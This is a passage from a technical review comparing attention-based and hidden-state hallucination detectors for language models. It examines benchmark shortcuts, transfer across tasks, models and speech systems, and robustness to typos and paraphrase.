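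The control's 0.98 shows that detection is easy for anything that can find the reference answer, which a model can do when its prompt contains it. The score doesn't show that an answer's wording alone reveals its label, because the control also has the reference, and a correct answer that is itself the reference would match perfectly. (The printed formula gives one score per pair of answers, so it's unclear how the control ranks the two.) Hussain and Kantarcioglu's rerun of HaluEval provides more direct evidence, with their hidden-state probe, DRIFT, scoring 0.96 on the supplied answers and 0.62 on answers the model wrote freely.

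None of the 22 detectors uses the language model's attention maps, so the near-chance scores of many of them are not evidence against attention features. The detectors use hidden states, token probabilities, sampled answers or the model's judgment of its own answer. DoLa compares the predictions of early and late layers. One detector has an attention component, but it is part of the detector's own classifier, not the language model.

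But attention features could benefit from the same flaw. If the prompt contains the reference answer, copying heads like those Bazarova and colleagues studied would attend strongly to that answer whenever the response repeats it. The feature would then detect a match with a reference that isn't available in real use.

Even when the prompt contains only one supplied answer, surface features of that answer can also reveal whether it is hallucinated. Dahlem and colleagues found that answer length alone nearly separates hallucinated from correct answers on HaluEval. This casts doubt on both of Aiersilan's HaluEval results, 0.998 for hidden states and up to 0.941 for attention entropy. The attention result came from the first layer, where queries and keys contain little more than each token's own identity, so the entropy of the last token's row depends heavily on which token comes last. If hallucinated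 answers more often end with a full stop, entropy could separate the groups without measuring whether the passage supports the answer. Aiersilan attributes the result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. Comparing answers of equal length with the same ending would help separate these explanations. The HaluEval scores of LapEigvals and SinkProbe avoid the problem of supplied answers, because Binkowski and colleagues had the models write their own.

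Supervised hidden-state probes still scored high on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as free of the flaw. DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, scored 0.911. Both averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. But the text control's HaluBench score is 0.77 in their table and about 0.50 in a diagram in the same paper. Volodichev and colleagues' word-frequency classifier, which used only the answers, not the reference, scored 0.84 on the unfiltered version. The samples differ, but the hidden states' lead over surface wording is probably nearer 0.1 than 0.4. The exact DRIFT score is also uncertain, because another table in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's paper gives 0.804 for training and testing on HaluBench.

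### Opposite results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied documents, with unsupported passages marked by human annotators. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that all their detectors scored close to chance on it and call it an unsolved benchmark, but their table shows 0.78 for a probe on how much hidden states vary between sampled answers. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark, also with linear probes on hidden states.

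In their method, an "observer" model reads the document, question and finished response without writing anything. The program averages the observer's hidden states over the response tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and gives these to a logistic regression. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 400 | 15,090 |
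| Test responses | 100 | 2,700 |
| Source of labels | human annotation | human annotation |
| Model that supplies hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B, 14B), Llama-3.1-8B |
| Precision of the model | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Pooling | DRIFT: mean over response; SAPLMA: last token | mean over response |
| Layers | DRIFT: four, at 60–85% of depth | one, at or just past the middle |
| Inputs to the classifier | DRIFT: 49,164 | 512 |
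| AUROC | DRIFT: 0.47; SAPLMA: 0.46 | 0.879–0.894 |

With 100 test responses, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test couldn't distinguish a weak detector from a useless one. But a detector as good as Rathmayr and colleagues' would almost never score 0.47, so the small test set doesn't explain the contradiction.

Rathmayr and colleagues also varied their own probes, which shows how much some of the other differences matter. In cross-validation on 5,000 responses, their probes scored 0.733 to 0.803. Using the final layer lowered the scores by 0.054 to 0.078. Using only the second-to-last token gave scores of 0.632 to 0.703. This may help explain SAPLMA's low score but not DRIFT's, since DRIFT averages over the response.

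The number of inputs to a probe also matters. With all 15,090 responses but without reducing the inputs to 512 numbers, the probes nearly memorised the training data and scored 0.786 to 0.851 on the test set. Tuning the penalty on large weights fixed this as well as the reduction did. DRIFT had far more inputs and far fewer examples, though its penalty was tuned too.

Compression and model choice are less likely causes. AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16 when Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 4-bit models for both. Larger observers did slightly better, so a 70-billion-parameter model shouldn't be at a disadvantage.

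The small training set is probably the most important of these differences, but nobody has tested the grounding probes with only 400 examples. The labels may also be a problem. RAGTruth's annotated responses come from six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the benchmark as one where the tested model responds freely, which leaves unclear whether Llama-3.3-70B wrote new responses or only read the original ones. If it read the originals, the human labels would be valid. If it wrote new responses, the labels would belong to different texts, and a detector could at best recognise risky prompts. Either way, the near-chance scores don't show how well hidden-state probes can perform at best. Rathmayr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAPLMA itself scored 0.803 on part of RAGTruth.

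Rathmayr and colleagues' own high scores don't come entirely from detecting unsupported claims either. In the test set's three equally large groups of tasks, the share of responses with hallucinations ranges from 17.8% to 64.3%, and the overall rate of 34.9% implies 22.6% for the third group. A detector that gave every response in a task group the same score, based only on that group's rate, would reach an AUROC of about 0.73. They therefore also compared responses within groups. For the 14B observer, the AUROC fell from 0.894 to an average of 0.859 within tasks and 0.857 within the six source models, and to 0.881 among responses of similar length. Most of the signal therefore remains when each control is applied separately.

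LettuceDetect, a smaller language model fine-tuned on the same annotations, reads only the text and also comes close, with an AUROC of 0.864. Averaging its score with the probe's raised the AUROC to 0.924, so the hidden states contain information that LettuceDetect doesn't capture. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't train an attention probe on these responses, so their results don't show whether attention or hidden states work better.

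### When the label is also the source

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a misleading score in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one labelled as deductive reasoning, one as inductive and one as abductive. A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but it could have done so just by recognising the benchmark. The abductive problems also had two answer options, while the others had four.

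Sahoo and colleagues then used linear regression to subtract from the hidden states what it could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. A new probe on what remained was 33.5% accurate, about chance level. They conclude that the separation came entirely from task format.

The experiment shows only that this design can't separate reasoning from format, and it leaves open whether the hidden states represent types of reasoning. Each benchmark has its own reasoning label, so subtracting one removes nearly all linear information about the other, whether it reflects format or reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this may have removed real signal, and they didn't run the fairer test of subtracting only the number of options and the length. The original probe was still almost perfect on the two four-option benchmarks alone, so the number of options can't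 fully explain its accuracy.

Attention features would have the same problem, because extra answer options add tokens to the prompt, which changes the attention map as well as the hidden states. RADAR's training traces and Noël's main comparison of proofs share this weakness. Collecting good and bad examples from the same source, as Chuang and colleagues did, would fix it.

Even then, the text can contain much of the signal. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether maths traces by two Qwen3 models would end in a correct answer. A classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. A hidden-state probe scored 0.81 for both. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions,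 so the hidden states contributed extra information. But no single probe was better than a rule based only on the trace's length at locating the step that made a trace unrecoverable.

An attention detector for reasoning should have to beat the same text features. Length and backtracking change where later tokens attend, which seems to affect the pattern that Chen and colleagues studied, even in correct solutions. On traces like these, an attention probe would need to score clearly above 0.78 to show that it adds information beyond the text.

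## What robustness means, and transfer to new tasks and models

In most of the comparisons so far, the test data resembled the training data. Papers on attention detectors often add that attention features are more robust than hidden states, meaning that they hold up better when conditions change. The word "robust" covers three different tests:

- New task or dataset: researchers train a detector on, say, news summaries and test it on answers to questions, with the same language model throughout.
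- New model: they train it on one language model's internal quantities and apply it to another's, without new labels.
- Corrupted input: the task and the model stay the same, but the prompt contains typing errors, deletions or similar damage.

A detector can pass one of these tests and fail another. A steady score on corrupted input isn't always a good sign, because the detector's suspicion score should rise if a typing error changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

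### Degrading less and working better

Suppose that on new data an attention detector's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.77, and a hidden-state probe's falls from 0.95 to 0.85. Chance is 0.5, so the attention detector keeps 90% of its margin over chance (0.27 of 0.30), and the hidden-state probe keeps 78% (0.35 of 0.45). The attention detector degrades less, but the hidden-state probe still performs better. If each further change in the data reduced each detector's margin by the same percentage, the attention detector would score higher only after the third change, counting this one.

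The size of a drop in score can also mislead. A detector that scores 0.52 on every test set shows no drop, even though it performs poorly. Overlap between training and test text inflates the original score, which makes the drop look larger. If the new test set is harder than the old one, every detector's score drops for reasons unrelated to transfer. The cleanest design keeps the test set fixed and changes only the detector's training data.

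### Why attention features might be steadier

There are usually fewer attention features than hidden-state features. Gemma-2-9B has 672 attention heads but 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so a probe with one feature per head is less able to memorise its training data.

Attention features probably also carry less information than hidden states about the topic and format of the text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a probe on LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states to recognise prompts that contain JSON, a structured data format. It scored a perfect 1.0. If most of the training responses to such prompts are hallucinated, a hallucination probe can do well just by recognising the format, which won't help on a dataset without JSON. Van Dijk also argues that hidden-state probes tend to pick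 up correlations specific to one task, but doesn't test this. Dubanowska and colleagues didn't train a format probe on attention features, so it isn't clear how much less information about format those features carry.

A stronger penalty on large weights or fewer inputs may fix much of the overfitting in hidden-state classifiers, as both did in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments on RAGTruth. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) supports this with paired examples from three models of about seven billion parameters. The difference between the two classes was almost entirely a shift along one direction, and removing that direction reduced detection to chance. The hard part is estimating how thousands of other dimensions vary together. A simple linear method that stabilises this estimate closed about 73% of the gap between a classifier using one dimension and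 one using all of them. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights scored 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs clearly beat it.

### The information argument

There is also a general argument against expecting too much from attention. Because attention maps are a product of the hidden states, the maps A can't contain more information about any label Y, such as "hallucinated", than the full set of hidden states H does:

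I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; H)

For any task, model or input, the best possible detector that reads all the hidden states is at least as good as the best possible detector that reads the attention maps. If attention features do better in practice, it must be because they leave out some information or because the hidden-state probe didn't read all the hidden states.

Leaving information out can help because a real probe learns from limited data. The inequality holds for each dataset separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the best probe for one dataset will work on another. If a feature contains no trace of the format, the probe can't learn to rely on the format.

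The other explanation is that most hidden-state probes use one layer, at one token or averaged over a few. A token's hidden state determines its query, but its attention weights also depend on the keys of all earlier tokens. The weights can't be recovered from the attention step's output either, because different weights can produce the same output. For example, a weight of 0.2 on a value of 4 adds 0.8, and so does 0.4 on a value of 2. An attention probe that uses every layer can therefore have information that a one-layer hidden-state probe lacks.

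Better hidden-state probes can recover some of this. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) predicts from the prompt alone whether the model will hallucinate. Its probe learns how much weight to give the hidden state at each position in the prompt, and it clearly beat a linear probe. (The "attention" in the title belongs to the detector. It doesn't use the language model's attention maps.)

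### AggTruth and the choice of heads

Matys and colleagues ran one of the most direct comparisons on new tasks. Their method, AggTruth, uses only the attention that each generated token gives to the supplied passage, and ignores attention to the instructions and the question. Each of its four versions reduces a head's weights on the passage to a different number: their sum, their entropy, their similarity to those of other heads in the layer, or their distance from the layer's average pattern (JS-Div).

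AggTruth also shifts the features by one position. A token affects attention only after the model has picked it, so Matys and colleagues describe each token with the attention row from the next step.

They trained logistic regressions on windows of eight tokens, with labels from GPT-4o. One set of detectors was trained on answers to Natural Questions and the other on summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the task it was not trained on. The hidden states come from the lowest of the three layers tested, which had the best average in three of the four models. AggTruth uses the sum for Llama-2 and Gemma-2, and JS-Div for the other two models.

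| Model | Detector | Answers → XSum | Answers → CNN/Daily Mail | Summaries → HotPotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Hidden states | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| | AggTruth, all heads | 0.582 | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.660 |
| | AggTruth, best selection | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hidden states | 0.606 | 0.623 | 0.860 | 0.768 |
| | AggTruth, all heads | 0.687 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.854 |
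| | AggTruth, best selection | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.853 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Hidden states | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.648 |
| | AggTruth, all heads | 0.651 | 0.633 | 0.702 | 0.636 |
| | AggTruth, best selection | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.702 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hidden states | 0.579 | 0.644 | 0.604 | 0.610 |
| | AggTruth, all heads | 0.637 | 0.590 | 0.697 | 0.572 |
| | AggTruth, best selection | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.749 | 0.625 |

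With the best selection of heads, AggTruth beats the hidden states in 13 of 16 cases and averages 0.691 against 0.644. But Matys and colleagues picked the selection method by its results on the test sets, including those for the new task, which isn't possible in real use. With all heads, AggTruth wins 10 of 16 cases and averages 0.675, still about 0.03 above the hidden states. However, the researchers also used test results to choose between the sum and JS-Div, and they didn't tune the hidden-state probes.

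XSum and HotPotQA each appear as a familiar task for one set of detectors and a new task for the other, so the same results also allow a comparison with the test set held fixed. These are the figures for Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | XSum: trained on summaries | XSum: trained on answers | HotPotQA: trained on answers | HotPotQA: trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.717 | 0.707 |
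| Lookback ratios | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.752 | 0.523 |
| AggTruth, all heads | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| AggTruth, best selection | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.723 | 0.724 |

Training on a different task from the one tested lowers the hidden-state detector's score by 0.075 on XSum and 0.010 on HotPotQA. AggTruth's score drops less with its best selection of heads, but on XSum it drops more than the hidden-state detector's when AggTruth uses all heads. The score of the lookback-ratio detector falls sharply on HotPotQA. Matys and colleagues suspect this is because the ratio includes the whole prompt, which changes with the task. Whether attention-based detectors degrade less than hidden-state ones here depends on the attention feature and heads they use.

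Matys and colleagues conclude that attention features overfit less than hidden states, because the Llama-2 hidden-state probes fell from above 0.93 in cross-validation to about 0.7 on another dataset for the same task. But overlapping windows may have inflated the cross-validation scores, as in Chuang and colleagues' same-task tests. The hidden states' instability on Gemma-2 is harder to dismiss. A last-layer hidden-state probe trained on summaries scored 0.316 on HotPotQA, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

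### A shortcut in RAGTruth

Dubanowska and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that none of the detectors they tested transfers. One of those detectors, ReDeEP, uses both attention and hidden states. It measures how strongly copying heads attend to the context and how much the feed-forward networks change the model's predictions, on the theory that hallucinations occur when stored knowledge overrides the document.

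ReDeEP had some of the best published scores on RAGTruth, but those scores pool three tasks with very different error rates. For LLaMA-2-7B, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the descriptions written from JSON data, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every response to a JSON task and nothing else. It scored 0.712, against 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP and 0.704 for SAPLMA, a trained hidden-state probe. Within single tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored 0.395 on JSON descriptions, 0.636 on answers and 0.577 on summaries. Its pooled score is higher than all three because many of the pairs used to calculate it contain responses from different tasks.

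Rathmayr and colleagues' better-trained probes depend less on this shortcut, since they kept most of their signal within single tasks.

Dubanowska and colleagues then changed the dataset. On Dolly, another set of document-based responses, ReDeEP with Llama-3-8B scored 0.622 when they tuned its settings on Dolly and 0.501 when they tuned them on RAGTruth. When they moved from RAGTruth to the question set SQuAD, the detectors for LLaMA-2-7B scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP scored 0.516, the same as in the paper's ordinary SQuAD results, so the move apparently didn't lower its already low score. A logistic regression on hidden states scored 0.686 in the ordinary results but no more than 0.55 after the move.

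Some of these near-chance scores may reflect badly placed thresholds instead of a lost signal. For the logistic regressions, the AUROC is often almost identical to the reported recall, as would happen if the evaluation code computed both from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A detector that flags every response would then get an AUROC of exactly 0.5, however well its scores rank the responses. In transfer between RAGTruth's tasks, a probe built on sparse autoencoders (networks that split hidden states into more interpretable features) flagged everything and scored exactly 0.5000 in five of six cases. SAPLMA's AUROC seems to come from real scores. It is a weak detector but hardly degrades on new tasks, averaging 0.55 there compared with 0.56 on familiar ones.

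The experiments show that a detector can score high on RAGTruth and still transfer poorly. They are weaker evidence about attention features in general, because ReDeEP was the only detector with an attention component. Probes on individual neurons, which have no attention component, show a similar drop. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across six areas, so those probes keep about a fifth of their margin over chance (0.5).

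### When hidden states transfer better

If hidden-state probes transfer badly because they have too many inputs, summarising the hidden states into fewer numbers should help. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested something close to this in six models, moving detectors between English and Arabic and between two sets of questions. It reduced hidden states and attention in the same way, by measuring how much each changes from one sampled layer to the next. In a 32-layer model, this leaves about 30 numbers for each.

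Alansari and colleagues trained a small neural network on one group of features at a time. Hidden-state features gave the strongest and most consistent results in most transfer settings. Attention features did moderately well and mattered most for particular models, such as the Arabic-focused Silma when the language changed.

Unlike most others, this comparison controls for the number of inputs, but it puts attention features at a disadvantage. Heads in different layers have no natural correspondence, so comparing attention between consecutive layers mixes unrelated heads, and no feature records how much attention goes to any part of the text. The questions come without documents, so the results apply only to correctness, not to grounding.

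With all the features together, transfer varied widely by model. Phi-4-mini scored 0.780 on Arabic questions after training on English ones, about the same as after training on Arabic (0.776). Silma's score fell from 0.789 to 0.433.

### Attention in speech models

Speech models test transfer under a much larger change in the input. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) studies two models that transcribe audio, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. In a correct transcription, the attention of some heads moves steadily through the recording as the text progresses, but in a hallucinated one it can fall back to the beginning of the audio.

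The detector uses four features per head: the share of attention on the audio relative to the generated text, the similarity between consecutive rows, the entropy over the audio, and the entropy over the text. Waldendorf and colleagues trained it on 40,000 recordings from VoxPopuli, a set of parliamentary speeches, and tested it on other VoxPopuli recordings and on CALLHOME, a set of noisier telephone calls.

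The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold loosens. Random guessing would score the same as the share of examples that are hallucinated, which is about 0.03 on VoxPopuli, and 0.21 (Qwen) or 0.16 (Voxtral) on CALLHOME.

| Detector | Qwen: VoxPopuli | Qwen: CALLHOME | Voxtral: VoxPopuli | Voxtral: CALLHOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
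| Entropy of output probabilities | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Attention, all heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Attention, 300 features | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Attention, 99 most stable features | – | – | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Qwen's scores on the two datasets are similar, which Waldendorf and colleagues take as a sign that the attention signal holds up. But the chance-level score is about seven times higher on CALLHOME, so an equal score there is a weaker result. Output entropy, which needs no training, scored 0.09 below attention on the other dataset but 0.06 above it on CALLHOME.

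The threshold set on the speeches failed more severely than the ranking. It flagged 67% to 79% of Qwen's telephone transcriptions, although only about 21% of all those transcriptions were hallucinated.

For Voxtral, a smaller set of features transferred better. Cutting the set from 3,840 to 99 lowered the score by 0.03 on the speeches but raised it by 0.09 on the calls, so attention features can overfit too. Qwen showed no such gain, as the score was 0.61 with all heads and 0.59 with 300 features.

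The detectors hardly transferred from transcription to translation. They scored 0.15 for Qwen and 0.08 for Voxtral, compared with 0.05 for chance and 0.44 for both models when trained on translations. The definition of a hallucination also changed, from a threshold on transcription errors to the worst 5% of translations by an automatic quality score, which may explain some of the failure. The two tasks shared only 8 to 32% of the 50 most useful heads for each feature, though this is more than the roughly 5% expected from random choice. Waldendorf and colleagues didn't test hidden states, so their study shows that attention features can fail on a new task but not whether hidden-state features would do better or worse.

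### LEMON and new models

Changing the model raises a different problem, because the probe's inputs no longer mean the same thing. The made-up lookback probe from earlier has weight 3 on head A, weight −2 on head B and a constant of −1. On the supported phrase, A's ratio was 0.6 and B's was 0.2, which gave a probability of 0.60. If another model has the same two heads in the opposite order, the probe computes 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.6 − 1 = −1.6, and the probability drops to 0.17.

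Real models differ in this way. The correlation of 0.04 between matching heads in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B came from a single token. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues repeated the comparison for 104 hallucinated tokens that both models had produced, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If someone swapped two heads, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, the model would compute exactly the same thing. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore designed LEMON so that reordering heads can't change its score. It works in four steps:

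1. LEMON builds a graph like CHARM's, with links where attention exceeds 0.1. It merges the prompt into one node and groups the response into windows of eight tokens.
2. Each node holds a grid with one cell per layer and head. A cell starts with the head's self-attention and the probability the model gave the tokens.
3. In the version that did best on hallucinations, the same small network updates every cell from the matching cells of linked nodes. A second network then follows each cell through the response so far.
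4. LEMON averages the results over all cells and turns the average into a score.

LEMON passes every cell through the same networks before averaging, so heads can be reordered or differ in number. This is more flexible than averaging the raw weights, which lets opposite changes cancel, because the networks can respond to a sudden change in a single head before the averaging. However, LEMON can't learn that a particular head is reliable. It also ignores the order of the layers, which is an approximation because that order affects the model's computation.

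Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained on five models at a time and tested on a sixth, using RAGTruth's three tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over the 18 combinations of model and task:

| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.481 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios, heads matched between models | 0.571 |
| LEMON without protection against reordering | 0.587 |
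| Token scores, no training | 0.598 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON, attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

Removing the protection against reordering lowers the score from 0.694 to 0.587, which is good evidence for the design. But token probabilities also contribute to the gain. A version trained on them alone does almost as well as the version with attention alone, and adding attention to the probabilities raises the score by about 0.05.

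The hidden-state baseline was unlikely to transfer well. Bar-Shalom and colleagues padded the shorter hidden states with zeros and compressed the result to 128 numbers, which treats the seventeenth entry in one model as equivalent to the seventeenth in another, although the two are no more comparable than attention heads in the same position. Layer 24 is also near the top of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, but only 60% of the way through the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B. The researchers matched heads between models for the lookback ratios but didn't try an equivalent for hidden states, even though they cite evidence that linear maps can relate different models' hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that a detector can be made to work on attention from an unfamiliar model, but not whether hidden states would transfer as well if they were matched with the same care.

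Attention has a practical advantage for transfer between models. Its weights are between 0 and 1 in every model, so the detector only has to handle differences in the number and order of heads.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied the trained detectors to ten further models, bringing the total to 16, on questions that the models answered from memory. LEMON averaged 0.677 and the token scores 0.538. LEMON's results ranged from 0.551 for Phi-4-mini, where the token scores did better at 0.597, to 0.794 for SmolLM2-1.7B. Each test set had only 53 to 100 responses. The token scores may also be a weak baseline, since the paper describes them as raw outputs before the softmax, which aren't true probabilities. The test didn't compare LEMON with hidden states or other attention detectors.

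LEMON seems to outperform simpler attention probes only when labels for the new model are scarce. Given ten labelled examples from the new model, a logistic regression on LEMON's features beat one on lookback ratios by 0.022. With more examples, the two did about equally well.

A detector can avoid the problem by always taking its signals from the same model. Volodichev and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues do this by running finished text through a fixed observer model. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) compares attention features with hidden states in that setting, using the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to process text written by SmolLM2. Its hidden-state detector reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.471 at finding where a hallucination begins, compared with 0.407 for Ogasa and Arase's attention features. The two detectors also use different classifiers,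 so the gap can't be attributed to the hidden states alone.

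## Hidden-state probes when the input is corrupted

Real prompts can contain typos, misread letters from scanners and gaps where speech recognition dropped words, so a detector has to handle such errors. A correctness probe's score should change when the corruption makes the model's answer wrong, so a fair test has to check the model's answers to the corrupted prompts.

A probe trained on clean text may fail on corrupted text because the hidden states no longer separate true from false, or because they still do but in a way the probe misses. Retraining the probe on corrupted text helps distinguish these cases.

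### Truthfulness probes on altered statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes for every kind of alteration. They wanted to know whether language models are sensitive to wording because their internal knowledge is unstable. Each example is a statement, or a question joined to one of its possible answers, and a detector has to judge whether it is true. They compared three detectors:

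- A linear probe reads the hidden state of the last token.
- A small neural network reads the same hidden state.
- P(True) uses no hidden states. It shows the model six worked examples, asks whether the statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies.

For the two probes, the researchers tested up to six layers per model and kept the layer that did best on the original text. They ran ten models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about subjects such as cities and animals. MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

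They altered the text in five ways:

- Typos: one to five random letter changes.
- Punctuation: a stray mark every 5 to 25 characters.
- Word order: sentences rearranged in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*.
- Translation: French or Spanish versions from a translation program.
- Negation: the opposite statement, with the label reversed to match.

To put these on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each version of a dataset was by its average perplexity. For a text of N tokens:

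perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. In a check on OLMo, a model with public training data, perplexity across the versions of True-False had a correlation of −0.69 with how often short sequences from the text appear in that data.

On the original True-False statements, all three detectors scored at least 0.96 with Llama-3.1-8B. On the four original datasets, the small network scored between 0.75 and 0.98. AUROC then fell as typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order raised the perplexity. The paper plots the lower scores but tabulates only the slope of AUROC against perplexity, where a more negative number means a faster decline:

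| Model | Network: True-False | Network: TruthfulQA | Network: OpenBookQA | Network: MMLU | P(True): True-False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |
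| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

Both trained probes performed worse on all four datasets in every Llama and OLMo model. Negation had almost no effect on them. Earlier researchers found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, so in that case the hidden states still held the information, but those probes failed to detect it. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain the decline.

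### How much the slopes show

The sizes of the slopes are harder to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't be below −1. The numbers are probably percentage points of AUROC per unit of perplexity. If so, a slope of −0.43 means AUROC falls by 0.043 when average perplexity rises by ten.

Such a slope depends on the change in perplexity as well as the fall in AUROC. If corruption lowers AUROC by 5 percentage points in two models, but raises perplexity by 5 in one and by 50 in the other, their slopes are −1 and −0.1. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, which may be partly why the 70-billion-parameter Llama looks the least robust. The choice of layers may also have hurt its result, since the researchers tested none of its 80 layers between the 28th and roughly the 72nd.

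The results for individual MMLU subjects raise the same concern. With Llama-3.1-8B, the five subjects with the steepest slopes, including professional medicine (−2.25) and high-school world history (−2.04), are also the five with the longest questions, and all five have low perplexity. A few typos hardly change the average perplexity of a 200-word passage, so even a small fall in AUROC can produce a steep slope. Haller and colleagues instead interpret differences between subjects as differences in how robustly the model learned them.

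Gemma's flat slopes are weak evidence of robustness too. For the linear probe, seven of the eight Gemma slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, which could happen if the probe failed to train and had an AUROC of about 0.5 on every version. The researchers excluded the smallest Llama from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its original AUROC was only 0.59 and could not fall much before reaching chance.

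Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of text, so a mismatch between training and test text can't explain their results. They conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. But corruption also adds variation to the hidden states, which makes the same signal harder to learn from the same number of examples. A probe could therefore do worse on corrupted text even if the model's knowledge were intact.

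Retraining a probe can itself create differences. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which Llama-3.1-8B had to tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival. Jayabahu trained truth probes only on conversations with the ally, then tested them on conversations with the rival. On the rival conversations from one version of the prompt, a probe retrained on that version scored 0.080, while a probe trained on a different version scored 0.986. Both had scored perfectly on conversations with the ally. Reporting a fixed probe alongside the retrained one would make results like Haller and colleagues' easier to interpret.

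In two tests of fixed probes on reworded text, one probe's score barely changed and the other's fell sharply. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a correctness probe on Qwen2-7B's hidden states for TruthfulQA answers. On unseen questions, it scored 0.94 with the original wording and 0.926 with lightly reworded answers, most of which only added stock phrases around the same answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found a drop from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. That probe distinguished models fine-tuned on right answers from models fine-tuned on wrong ones, so it may have detected traces of the fine-tuning instead of truth.

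### What one typo does to the hidden states

A typo's effect on a probe depends on where the probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and compared the hidden states before and after. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B at four depths each.

At the altered token, the hidden state turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. For a vector of length R that turns by an angle θ, the distance between the old and new positions is:

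‖x′ − x‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

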